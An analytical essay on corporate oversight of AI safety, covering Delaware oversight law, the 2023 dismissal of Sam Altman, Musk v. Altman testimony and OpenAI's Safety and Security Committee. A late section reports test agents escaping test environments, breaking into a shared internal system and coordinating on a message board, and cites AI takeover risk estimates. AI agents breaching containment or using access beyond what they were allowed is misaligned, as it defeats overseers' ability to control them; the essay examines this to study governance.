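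Some lawyers think courts have become stricter. Doru Gavril, who defends companies such as Alphabet and Tesla, argues in Freshfields' 2026 podcast *Check Engine Light* that directors can now lose an oversight claim significantly more easily than ten years ago. He says it is no longer enough for a board to receive information passively. If a product could injure or kill people, he says, the company needs controls over that danger and should test them from time to time. He suggests that an internal expert brief the board on AI for ten minutes once or twice a year.

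As a lawyer who advises boards, Gavril has some reason to emphasise the danger. The claim that courts now judge directors with hindsight is hard to reconcile with *Marchand*, in which Strine wrote that the court was not examining, after the fact, how well a board's system had worked. Two ten-minute briefings a year would help directors show that they had made an effort, but would be of little use to Ines, who has nine days left. Gavril adds that the standard may be more permissive in Nevada and Texas, so a company's choice of state could also affect what its board has to do.

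### Benefit corporations and charities

Directors of a public benefit corporation also have a duty of oversight, but they have more freedom to act on what they learn than directors of an ordinary corporation. Anthropic's charter says the company's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term ...", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the company's structure as its outside lawyers. Its directors can therefore delay a release for humanity's sake without arguing that the delay will eventually benefit stockholders. A stockholder might also cite the charter as evidence that safety is the company's central risk, though an ordinary corporation that sells AI models could hardly deny that safety is its central risk too.

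The public cannot enforce that mission. Delaware's statute lets only stockholders sue over how directors balance the interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% would be worth $10 billion, so only the largest investors could sue, and many of them may prefer an early release. Listing the company would lower the threshold to $2 million, which many funds and some employees could meet.

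Even then, they would probably lose, because the law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. The 2% threshold appears to apply only to suits about balancing, so a stockholder with fewer shares could still bring an ordinary oversight claim on the company's behalf.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that a charity has no stockholders and that its directors serve its mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Sam Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. He also thought it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the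 board complete and reliable information.

Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 so far. He had never testified as an expert before. One of Microsoft's lawyers tried to discredit him for knowing nothing about AI technology, but he arguably didn't need that knowledge to explain a charity board's responsibilities. More importantly, his opinion rested on facts that Musk's side still had to prove. He was also describing the customary practices of nonprofits, and a board can fall short of good practice without any of its directors being personally liable.

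Schizer's standard is nevertheless useful because it does not depend on harm. If he is right, a charity's board should confront a chief executive who withholds safety information even if nothing goes wrong. Stockholders in a for-profit company, by contrast, usually sue over the board's oversight only after the company has lost money. But Schizer's standard is harder to enforce because nobody owns a charity. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, such as those who secured OpenAI's 2025 agreements.

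### When a safety framework becomes law

When Bommasani and colleagues wrote, a company that breached its own safety policy might not have broken any law. A 2025 California law now allows the state to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to follow its published safety framework.

This could strengthen the duty of oversight considerably. Allen tied directors' liability to losses from breaking the law, and Strine required boards to try to monitor a company's "central compliance risks". For a large AI developer, failing to comply with the framework is now arguably one of those risks. If Ines's company promised to test the version of a model that it releases, relying on a three-week-old test to release it might be illegal. Directors who had never tried to monitor compliance with the framework could not easily defend the release as an ordinary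 business risk.

In Blue Bell, the recall and the shutdown caused the damage. I therefore don't find it very persuasive to object that $1 million is trivial for such a company and that a court might not consider so small a penalty a central risk.

Blue Bell's customers and lenders reacted to the contamination itself. An AI company that broke its own safety rules could lose far more from lost business than from penalties.

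A stronger objection is that companies write their own frameworks. OpenAI's lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, and Anthropic's no longer contains a general commitment to pause. A release can therefore comply with the company's framework even if it alarms many staff. The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, which would leave directors with less to monitor.

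The legal test remains lenient, too. A board that has a safety committee and receives regular compliance reports has a good defence even if the reports are wrong. Any damages would go to the company, because the suit concerns the company's losses. If a model harmed thousands of people but hardly affected the company's value, there would be little to recover. The argument from binding frameworks is probably most useful before a release, when a company's lawyers can use it to persuade directors to ask whether staff have followed the rules.

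### Two boards at Ines's company

Suppose no staff report reaches the directors of Ines's company. The company releases the model, someone uses it to help make a pathogen, and the company loses billions of dollars as customers leave. If the board had no safety committee, set aside no regular time for safety and did not require management to report on it, a stockholder suit against the directors would closely resemble Blue Bell and Boeing. It would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

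The outcome would probably be different if a board committee met every quarter and management had to give it the test results. If management withheld the one important fact, stockholders could point out that the directors heard only favourable results and that staff had no way to reach them. But their claim would probably still fail, because the directors did set up a reporting system and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what officers tell them.

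Now suppose the company does have a channel to the board. Over six months, Ines and two other evaluators each report that the company is relying on tests of outdated versions. The reports appear in the committee's papers, but the directors never discuss them, and the release goes ahead. Stockholders couldn't claim that the board had no reporting system. They would have a much better claim that the directors consciously ignored its warnings, and they could probably support it with the committee's papers and minutes.

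They would still have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A single report based on forty questions might not be a clear enough warning, but three reports from different evaluators would be harder to dismiss. If the directors had questioned the head of safety and received a plausible answer, they would probably be protected. They would be less protected if they kept accepting assurances as contrary evidence grew, as Boeing's directors allegedly did after the first crash.

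Directors who receive staff reports and ignore them are therefore at more legal risk than those who hear only from management every quarter. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a board is safer without a channel that brings it many written warnings. Directors can reduce their legal risk by recording a response to each serious report, even if it is only a request for a new test and a note of the result. The record would help show good faith, and the company could use it to tell Ines what happened to her concern.

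## The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and what the board had been told

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, after the company's chief scientist had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo warning them about him. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four gave up their seats on the board.

OpenAI's board was unusually free to dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI was a charity with a mission to develop AI safely for humanity's benefit, and its board controlled the for-profit business. Investors could not vote the directors out for putting safety ahead of profit.

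Much of what outsiders know about the directors' reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which the people involved testified under oath. Other details come from former directors' public statements in 2024. The testimony carries more weight because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can question the witnesses, but the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier.

### Who spoke to the directors

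The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ran the business. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors. Sutskever could raise a concern with the other directors as a fellow board member, which Ines cannot do.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided in her. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, the independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote in a memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because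 he worried about leaks. He also thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Reuters reported that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence. His deposition gave a slightly different account, in which he had considered Altman's removal for at least that long, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The timing of the dismissal therefore seems to have depended at least partly on who was still on the board, not only on new information about a model.

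Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already complained to Altman himself. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also objected that the company's top goal was to earn $100 million in revenue, regardless of how. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported that jurors at the trial watched a recording in which she said Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

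McCauley testified that the directors' concerns fell into a few groups, which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. In these accounts, the staff who reached the directors were executives, and they complained mostly about Altman's honesty and management. Murati said under oath that her concerns were "completely management related". She did not present them as safety concerns, though a director who heard her might reasonably have seen a safety problem in them.

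### What they had heard about safety

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which reviewed risky releases. It was not a board of directors, and OpenAI's directors depended on others to tell them whether it had done its work. Several of the complaints against Altman concern this body or what he told the directors:

| Allegation | Who made it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
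| OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the directors, who found out on Twitter | Toner, in a 2024 podcast | Recollection, not under oath |
| GPT-4 went into a test in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it | Press accounts of the trial and the dismissal | Unclear what Altman knew or told the directors |
| Altman wrongly said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review | Murati | Sworn; Altman rejects testimony that he is dishonest |
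| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the review | Musk's lawyer | A claim he hoped to prove; the jury made no finding on it |
| Altman misled a director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner | McCauley | Sworn; Altman rejects testimony that he is dishonest |

On the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports Murati's testimony that Altman incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared the model to bypass the safety board. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that she contacted Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review anyway. TokenFeed is a weak source for such an important detail, but if it is right, the safeguard worked because Murati doubted Altman's assurance and checked it with Kwon. The directors would then have had evidence that Altman had made a false statement about a safety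 process, which is serious, but not evidence that a model had been released without review.

Sutskever could not confirm that no review took place, the larger claim that Musk's lawyer put to David Schizer. Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode, but he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. Some coverage of McCauley's testimony places the Turbo dispute in India, confusing it with the earlier GPT-4 test. TechCrunch treats the GPT-4 test as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

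Even a completed review would not have proved a model safe. According to Lopatto's live coverage, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy in her deposition and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the tests were that rough, directors had even more reason to want an honest account of who ran them and what they left out.

Toner made a similar point in the 2024 podcast, which Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) summarises. She called it "totally impossible" for a board to work when it can't trust the chief executive, its main source of information about the company. McCauley likewise testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed. On this view, a chief executive's honesty is a safety matter even if every model released so far has been harmless. The argument is sound but needs explaining, and the directors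 did not explain it to the staff in time.

### A long memo from a narrow base

The memo had less evidence behind it than its length suggests. It included a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job. Murati had heard this from another executive and passed it on, but Sutskever did not check it with that executive. He also did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, although the section on that episode depended on what Kwon had said. When asked why he had not spoken to people the memo named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

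Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain other staff. He did not know whether they had, and he did not recall discussing it with them. They may have made enquiries without telling him, and Toner said in 2024 that several executives had come forward. But the directors could have asked the lawyer about the advice, since they were preparing to dismiss Altman partly over what he had said about it.

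Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he still thought second-hand information useful as "an invitation for further investigation". By the same rule, if a senior colleague told Ines's directors that a test report was out of date, they should ask to see Ines's forty answers before confronting anyone.

Secrecy made it harder for the directors to check what they had been told. Each extra interview increased the risk that Altman would find out, and Toner said they kept their plans secret for that reason. They could have asked an outside lawyer to investigate, as their successors did, though that might also have alerted him.

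### Five days in November

The directors announced the dismissal on 17 November and said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Staff and investors spent two days guessing at the reason before a fuller statement on 19 November said his lack of transparency had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company.

The directors may have said so little partly to protect the people who had complained. Their best evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and naming her would have exposed her. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. Murati had apparently said she would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati had to help do that, so each seems to have been waiting for the other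 to convince the staff.

By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, from outside the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees, most of the company, then signed a letter threatening to accept his offer. Murati signed first, and early on Monday she texted a Microsoft executive that they were "close to having the board resign".

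Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign credible, because without it hundreds of people would have been threatening to leave good jobs with no new ones arranged. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied computing power, so it could give Altman's team money and computers. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a charity that had lost its researchers.

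Staff also had financial reasons to want Altman back, since many owned shares that would have lost value if most employees had left. It is hard to measure how much this influenced them. Joshua Achiam, who praised Altman's leadership at the trial, acknowledged holding equity worth more than $10 million, according to Local News Matters, but he was speaking in 2026, when OpenAI was worth far more than in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his own shares.

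Sutskever signed the letter too, days after voting for the dismissal. He said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati gave a similar reason for supporting Altman's return. They both thought OpenAI's collapse would be worse than his return, so they could support it and still believe the original complaints.

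Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter for another reason. Business Insider reported her testimony that she thought Microsoft would care less about safety. The signatories were threatening to go to Microsoft only if the board refused to give way, so the letter was also a way to keep the work at OpenAI. The directors thought a chief executive they couldn't supervise was a danger to safety, but Campbell feared where the staff would end up without him. If the directors had consulted safety staff beforehand, they might have heard that objection in time to plan for it.

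The two sides also disagreed about what the mission required. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but for him the answer that weekend was "definitely" no. Toner's position is defensible for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, not to preserve itself, but it was very unlikely to reassure people who were deciding whether to leave.

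That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which company had approached the other first, and his is only one account of the weekend. A merger might have kept a safety-minded company in charge, but many staff would have seen it as handing their work to a rival.

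### Poor judgement or a weak structure

One explanation for the reversal is that the directors misjudged the strength of their case and of their support. Sutskever, who had voted with them, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. The directors relied on an executive who would not defend the decision in public, and they had not prepared an explanation that would persuade an engineer who liked Altman and had never seen the memo.

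Toner and McCauley instead argued in The Economist in May 2024 that "even with every advantage", self-governance like OpenAI's would not be enough, and that governments had to regulate AI companies. They had an obvious interest in an explanation that puts less blame on them, but the events do support it. The directors gave way because the staff could leave together and a rich partner was ready to hire them, not because a court overturned the dismissal or stockholders voted the directors out.

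Poor preparation probably explains why the directors lost so quickly and completely. If Murati had publicly supported them and confirmed the main facts, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But Nadella would still have had reason to protect Microsoft's investment, and staff would still have owned shares. A board structure offers weak protection if it works only when part-time directors make no mistakes, especially if they must confront a popular chief executive whose company is growing fast.

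The directors also had less drastic options for some of the problems. They could have required the deployment safety board to report its decisions directly to them, along with any release that had skipped review. This would have dealt with the GPT-4 Turbo problem without relying on Altman's word. It would not have repaired their relationship with him, and McCauley's testimony about his resistance to oversight suggests that he might have resisted this requirement too.

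### What the law firm found

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The committee's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board after the dismissal. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman.

The investigators' finding that no safety concern required Altman's dismissal is evidence against the popular story that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it is weaker evidence about the reasons they gave. A safety concern can be real without making a dismissal necessary, and Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that involved honesty and resistance to oversight. Investigators could class a false statement about a safety review as a problem of management or trust, and so reach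 their finding without contradicting most of Toner's account.

Taylor and Summers were also defending a company they now oversaw. Sutskever, whom the law firm interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt their independence but said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### What the trial decided

When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in May 2026 whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He acknowledged he had heard that people called him deceptive, but told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also defended OpenAI, saying that hard work had created an "extremely large charity". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that he also accused Musk of wanting to profit from OpenAI.

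The jury had to consider whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk wanted them to pay up to $134 billion. He also asked the judge to remove Brockman and Altman, whose dismissal by the board in 2023 had not lasted.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to file, and they concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", according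 to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. They did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors, whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a review or whether the board had been right to dismiss him. OpenAI therefore can't cite the verdict as proof that Altman told the truth, nor can his critics present the testimony against him as a court's finding. Even a decision on the merits might not have settled those questions, because the claims concerned a charity's purpose and money, and a jury could have decided them without judging any model's safety.

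The reversal of Altman's dismissal also changed who would hear future warnings. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. The Safety and Security Committee now oversees safety, and its chair, Zico Kolter, told the same court that releases had been delayed over safety.

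## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Six months after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board set up a safety committee. The committee was at first advisory and included Altman. It can now block model releases, and Altman is no longer a member.

The Safety and Security Committee appears to have five members, all part-time. Zico Kolter, the chair, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is an alignment researcher. Adam D'Angelo heads the question-and-answer site Quora. He was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and the only one of them who kept his board seat. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman was general counsel of Sony.

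### How the committee gained its power

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and directors Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman were also members. The other members were five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

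Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, months after directors had dismissed him because they did not trust what he told them. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, as described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair, and Altman and Taylor left. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

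The September announcement doesn't list the five employees as members either. They were managers, so they had probably not given ordinary staff much of a voice, but they knew the tests first-hand. OpenAI instead promised "regular engagement" between the committee and representatives of its safety and security teams. The committee therefore relied more on briefings, though it was also more independent of Altman.

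According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI proposed a restructuring in December 2024 that would have left its nonprofit with no oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for a list of commitments.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
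|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter, who may not be a director of the for-profit company |
| Altman a member | Yes | No | No |
| Power over releases | Advice to the full board | May delay a release | May halt a release even if the model passes the company's own thresholds |
| Outside notice of changes to its powers | None promised | None promised | Advance notice to the California Attorney General |

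The committee's power to halt a release may predate 2025. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) describes it as a power the committee "has and will continue to have", and Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authority (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI must now keep the committee within the nonprofit and notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement.

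The wording about thresholds would matter to someone like Ines, whose model falls just below one in the test report. A committee with the same powers as OpenAI's could still stop the release without proving that the model had crossed the threshold. It would only have to know of a reason to doubt the report.

### The mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The California agreement says they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also applies to decisions committee members make in that role.

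If delaying a model's release by a month would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, directors of most public benefit corporations could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing it, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do so when the decision is about safety or security. They could still argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The rule doesn't clearly forbid such arguments, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause. A director who favored release would therefore have to justify it by the mission, and other directors could challenge that justification, but the rule would not necessarily require the director to vote differently.

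The nonprofit also has money at stake. It owns shares and will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. Read literally, the rule excludes the nonprofit's financial interest too, because the nonprofit is a stockholder. But the committee's members would still know how much a successful launch could add to the nonprofit's funds.

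In his interview, Kolter said the committee was concerned with "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, including the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. This supports the broader reading of "safety and security", which covers harm to distressed users. The interview does not bind the company, though, and other cases are less clear. For example, Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which directors might see as ordinary business.

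### From a briefing to an order

OpenAI (2025) noted in a summary of its safety commitments for the Paris AI summit that the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the company's leaders. According to the September 2024 announcement, those leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behave after release.

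The 2025 agreements also give Kolter the right to attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and its committees. He receives the information those directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety and security. But these rights don't give him information about a problem if managers haven't told the directors about it.

The committee can respond by asking for more data, requiring safeguards or halting the release. It has no engineers of its own, so management must carry out its orders. To make those orders binding, the nonprofit and the company promised to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. OpenAI had to give this contract to the California Attorney General, but it has not published the contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority.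 An employee could not look up, for instance, whether the committee could stop an internal test.

If executives ignored an order, the nonprofit could presumably enforce the contract. It could also replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be acting against a board they belong to.

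Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But they would need to hear about it first, and the regular meetings California secured are with senior company staff and the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee. The agreement doesn't require the safety committee to meet the state's lawyers.

Kolter and Christiano are better protected from investors than the committee's other three members. The company's stockholders can remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Such a vote could not remove Kolter or Christiano from the committee, because neither is a director of the company. The other three could lose their company seats this way but would stay on the nonprofit's board.

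### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he answered the question under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he testified, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

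This is the best available evidence that the committee uses its powers. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying when OpenAI restructured that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Kolter's account fits that description fairly well. But he was describing his own committee, and he did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. Two short delays to minor products would suggest a much weaker committee than two long delays to the company's most important models.

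The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. They suggest that management normally waits for the committee's questions before a launch, although the Preparedness Framework does not require this. A question is also an easy way to find an error. If a director asked which version of a model the test report described, Ines's managers would have to check, and the launch might slip by a few days without anyone ordering a delay.

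The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate. Kolter spoke of requests in his testimony and in the earlier interview, whereas the agreements let the committee *require* safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee tried to block a flagship model for three months while a competitor released one.

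### Staff and conflicts of interest

In September 2026 two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, used the name Not For Private Gain to publish an assessment of OpenAI's restructuring. They had campaigned against OpenAI's plans and still call the restructuring a major loss for the public. But they found Kolter's testimony encouraging and judged OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

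Their main worry was that the committee has nobody to do its work between meetings. They found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive when they wrote. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight role. OpenAI may also have lent staff to the committee without announcing it.

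The nonprofit could fix this problem fairly easily. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff, either the nonprofit's directors don't think it needs any or they haven't pushed for them. Employees on loan from the company could read test logs for the committee, but they would have the same reasons as other employees to avoid upsetting their managers, so the committee would do better to hire its own evaluators for the most sensitive questions.

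The assessment also found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the clearest case on the committee, since Quora's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that critics published a year after the restructuring, adds that he owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Neither tie shows that he has voted for a release he thought unsafe, and a customer might even want OpenAI's models to be more reliable. But he could lose money if the committee slowed the company down, and the mission-only rule relies on directors to set such interests aside.

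Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each organization. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the charity first.

### What it could have known before the breach

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, it said the committee was overseeing the review. Managers were also regularly briefing the committee on new controls, which slowed research. They planned to discuss the review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once it was finished.

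The committee's role before then is unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes from test environments. It may not have known about them, even if managers gave it every briefing OpenAI had promised. Those briefings cover major releases, technical assessments of models and monitoring after launch. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the breach, and that model's conduct during a test, not its score, should have caused alarm.

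Even franker managers could not have told the committee everything, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board when the tests restarted. But they could have reported that agents had broken into a shared internal system. Kolter, who has studied machine learning for most of his career, might then have asked why the agents were doing this, as well as how they got in.

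The committee probably had the authority to act, even though there was no release to halt. The agreements cover "model development and deployment", and the committee can require safeguards other than holding back a release. On a natural reading, it could have told OpenAI to keep the tests closed until someone had studied the agents' behaviour.

The assessment rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the breach. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the rule governs directors' decisions, and staff and managers made the known decisions to continue and restart the tests. If nobody asked a director, the company did not break the rule, but the rule did not protect anyone either. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and could ask what the committee heard and when.

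### How staff can reach the committee

Neither OpenAI's announcements about the committee nor the California agreement gives employees the right to approach the committee. The closest they come is a promise of regular engagement with representatives of the safety and security teams. OpenAI has not said who chooses the representatives or whether they can meet the committee without their managers, which would matter to an evaluator with a concern about their own head of department.

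The committee can reach staff more easily than staff can reach the committee. The nonprofit is entitled to access the company's employees, models and research when it reasonably needs them for its mission. Kolter could therefore ask to hear from somebody like Ines, but he would first need to know that she had a concern. The Preparedness Framework would not help her much, because as of September 2026 it had not been updated to reflect the committee's place in the nonprofit or the committee's power to require safeguards.

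Employees can write to the directors directly. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 emailed them, but only after losing their jobs. Korbak and colleagues disputed their dismissals and also asked the company to keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the organisation, and not to build models that are harder to monitor. The committee could influence both decisions, whatever it thinks of the dismissals.

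There has since been some progress on the first request. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes. If the assessors could also take their findings straight to the committee, its members would no longer rely on management for nearly everything they know.

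### Paul Christiano joins

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, worked on training models from human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. In that role, he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal does not appear to limit his work on the committee, but it means the government has lost his help with evaluations.

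Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This does not necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic, since a 15% chance of an outcome he thinks could kill most people is high by most standards.

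Christiano's appointment makes it less likely that a warning will fail because no director understands it. Researchers who fear losing control of AI also now have a director who publicly shares that fear. But he is only one of the committee's five members, and his main worry is that AI systems will soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, which could happen inside a company before it releases anything. To act on that worry, the committee would have to intervene in training and internal use, where its powers are less clearly defined and it has no known record of intervening.

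Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee makes that difficult, because it keeps its proceedings confidential and the public learned of its two formal requests only through a lawsuit. It could publish the number of delays each year and a one-sentence reason for each without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

By late October 2026, OpenAI also needed a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) supports this, since it requires only that two directors not be on the company's board. California's wording, "at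 least one current NFP director", could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025 had to give up their company seat. That reading seems strained, and there is no sign that California has insisted on it.

### The missing annual report

The California agreement also requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The agreement gives no exact date, so the company could argue that it is not late.

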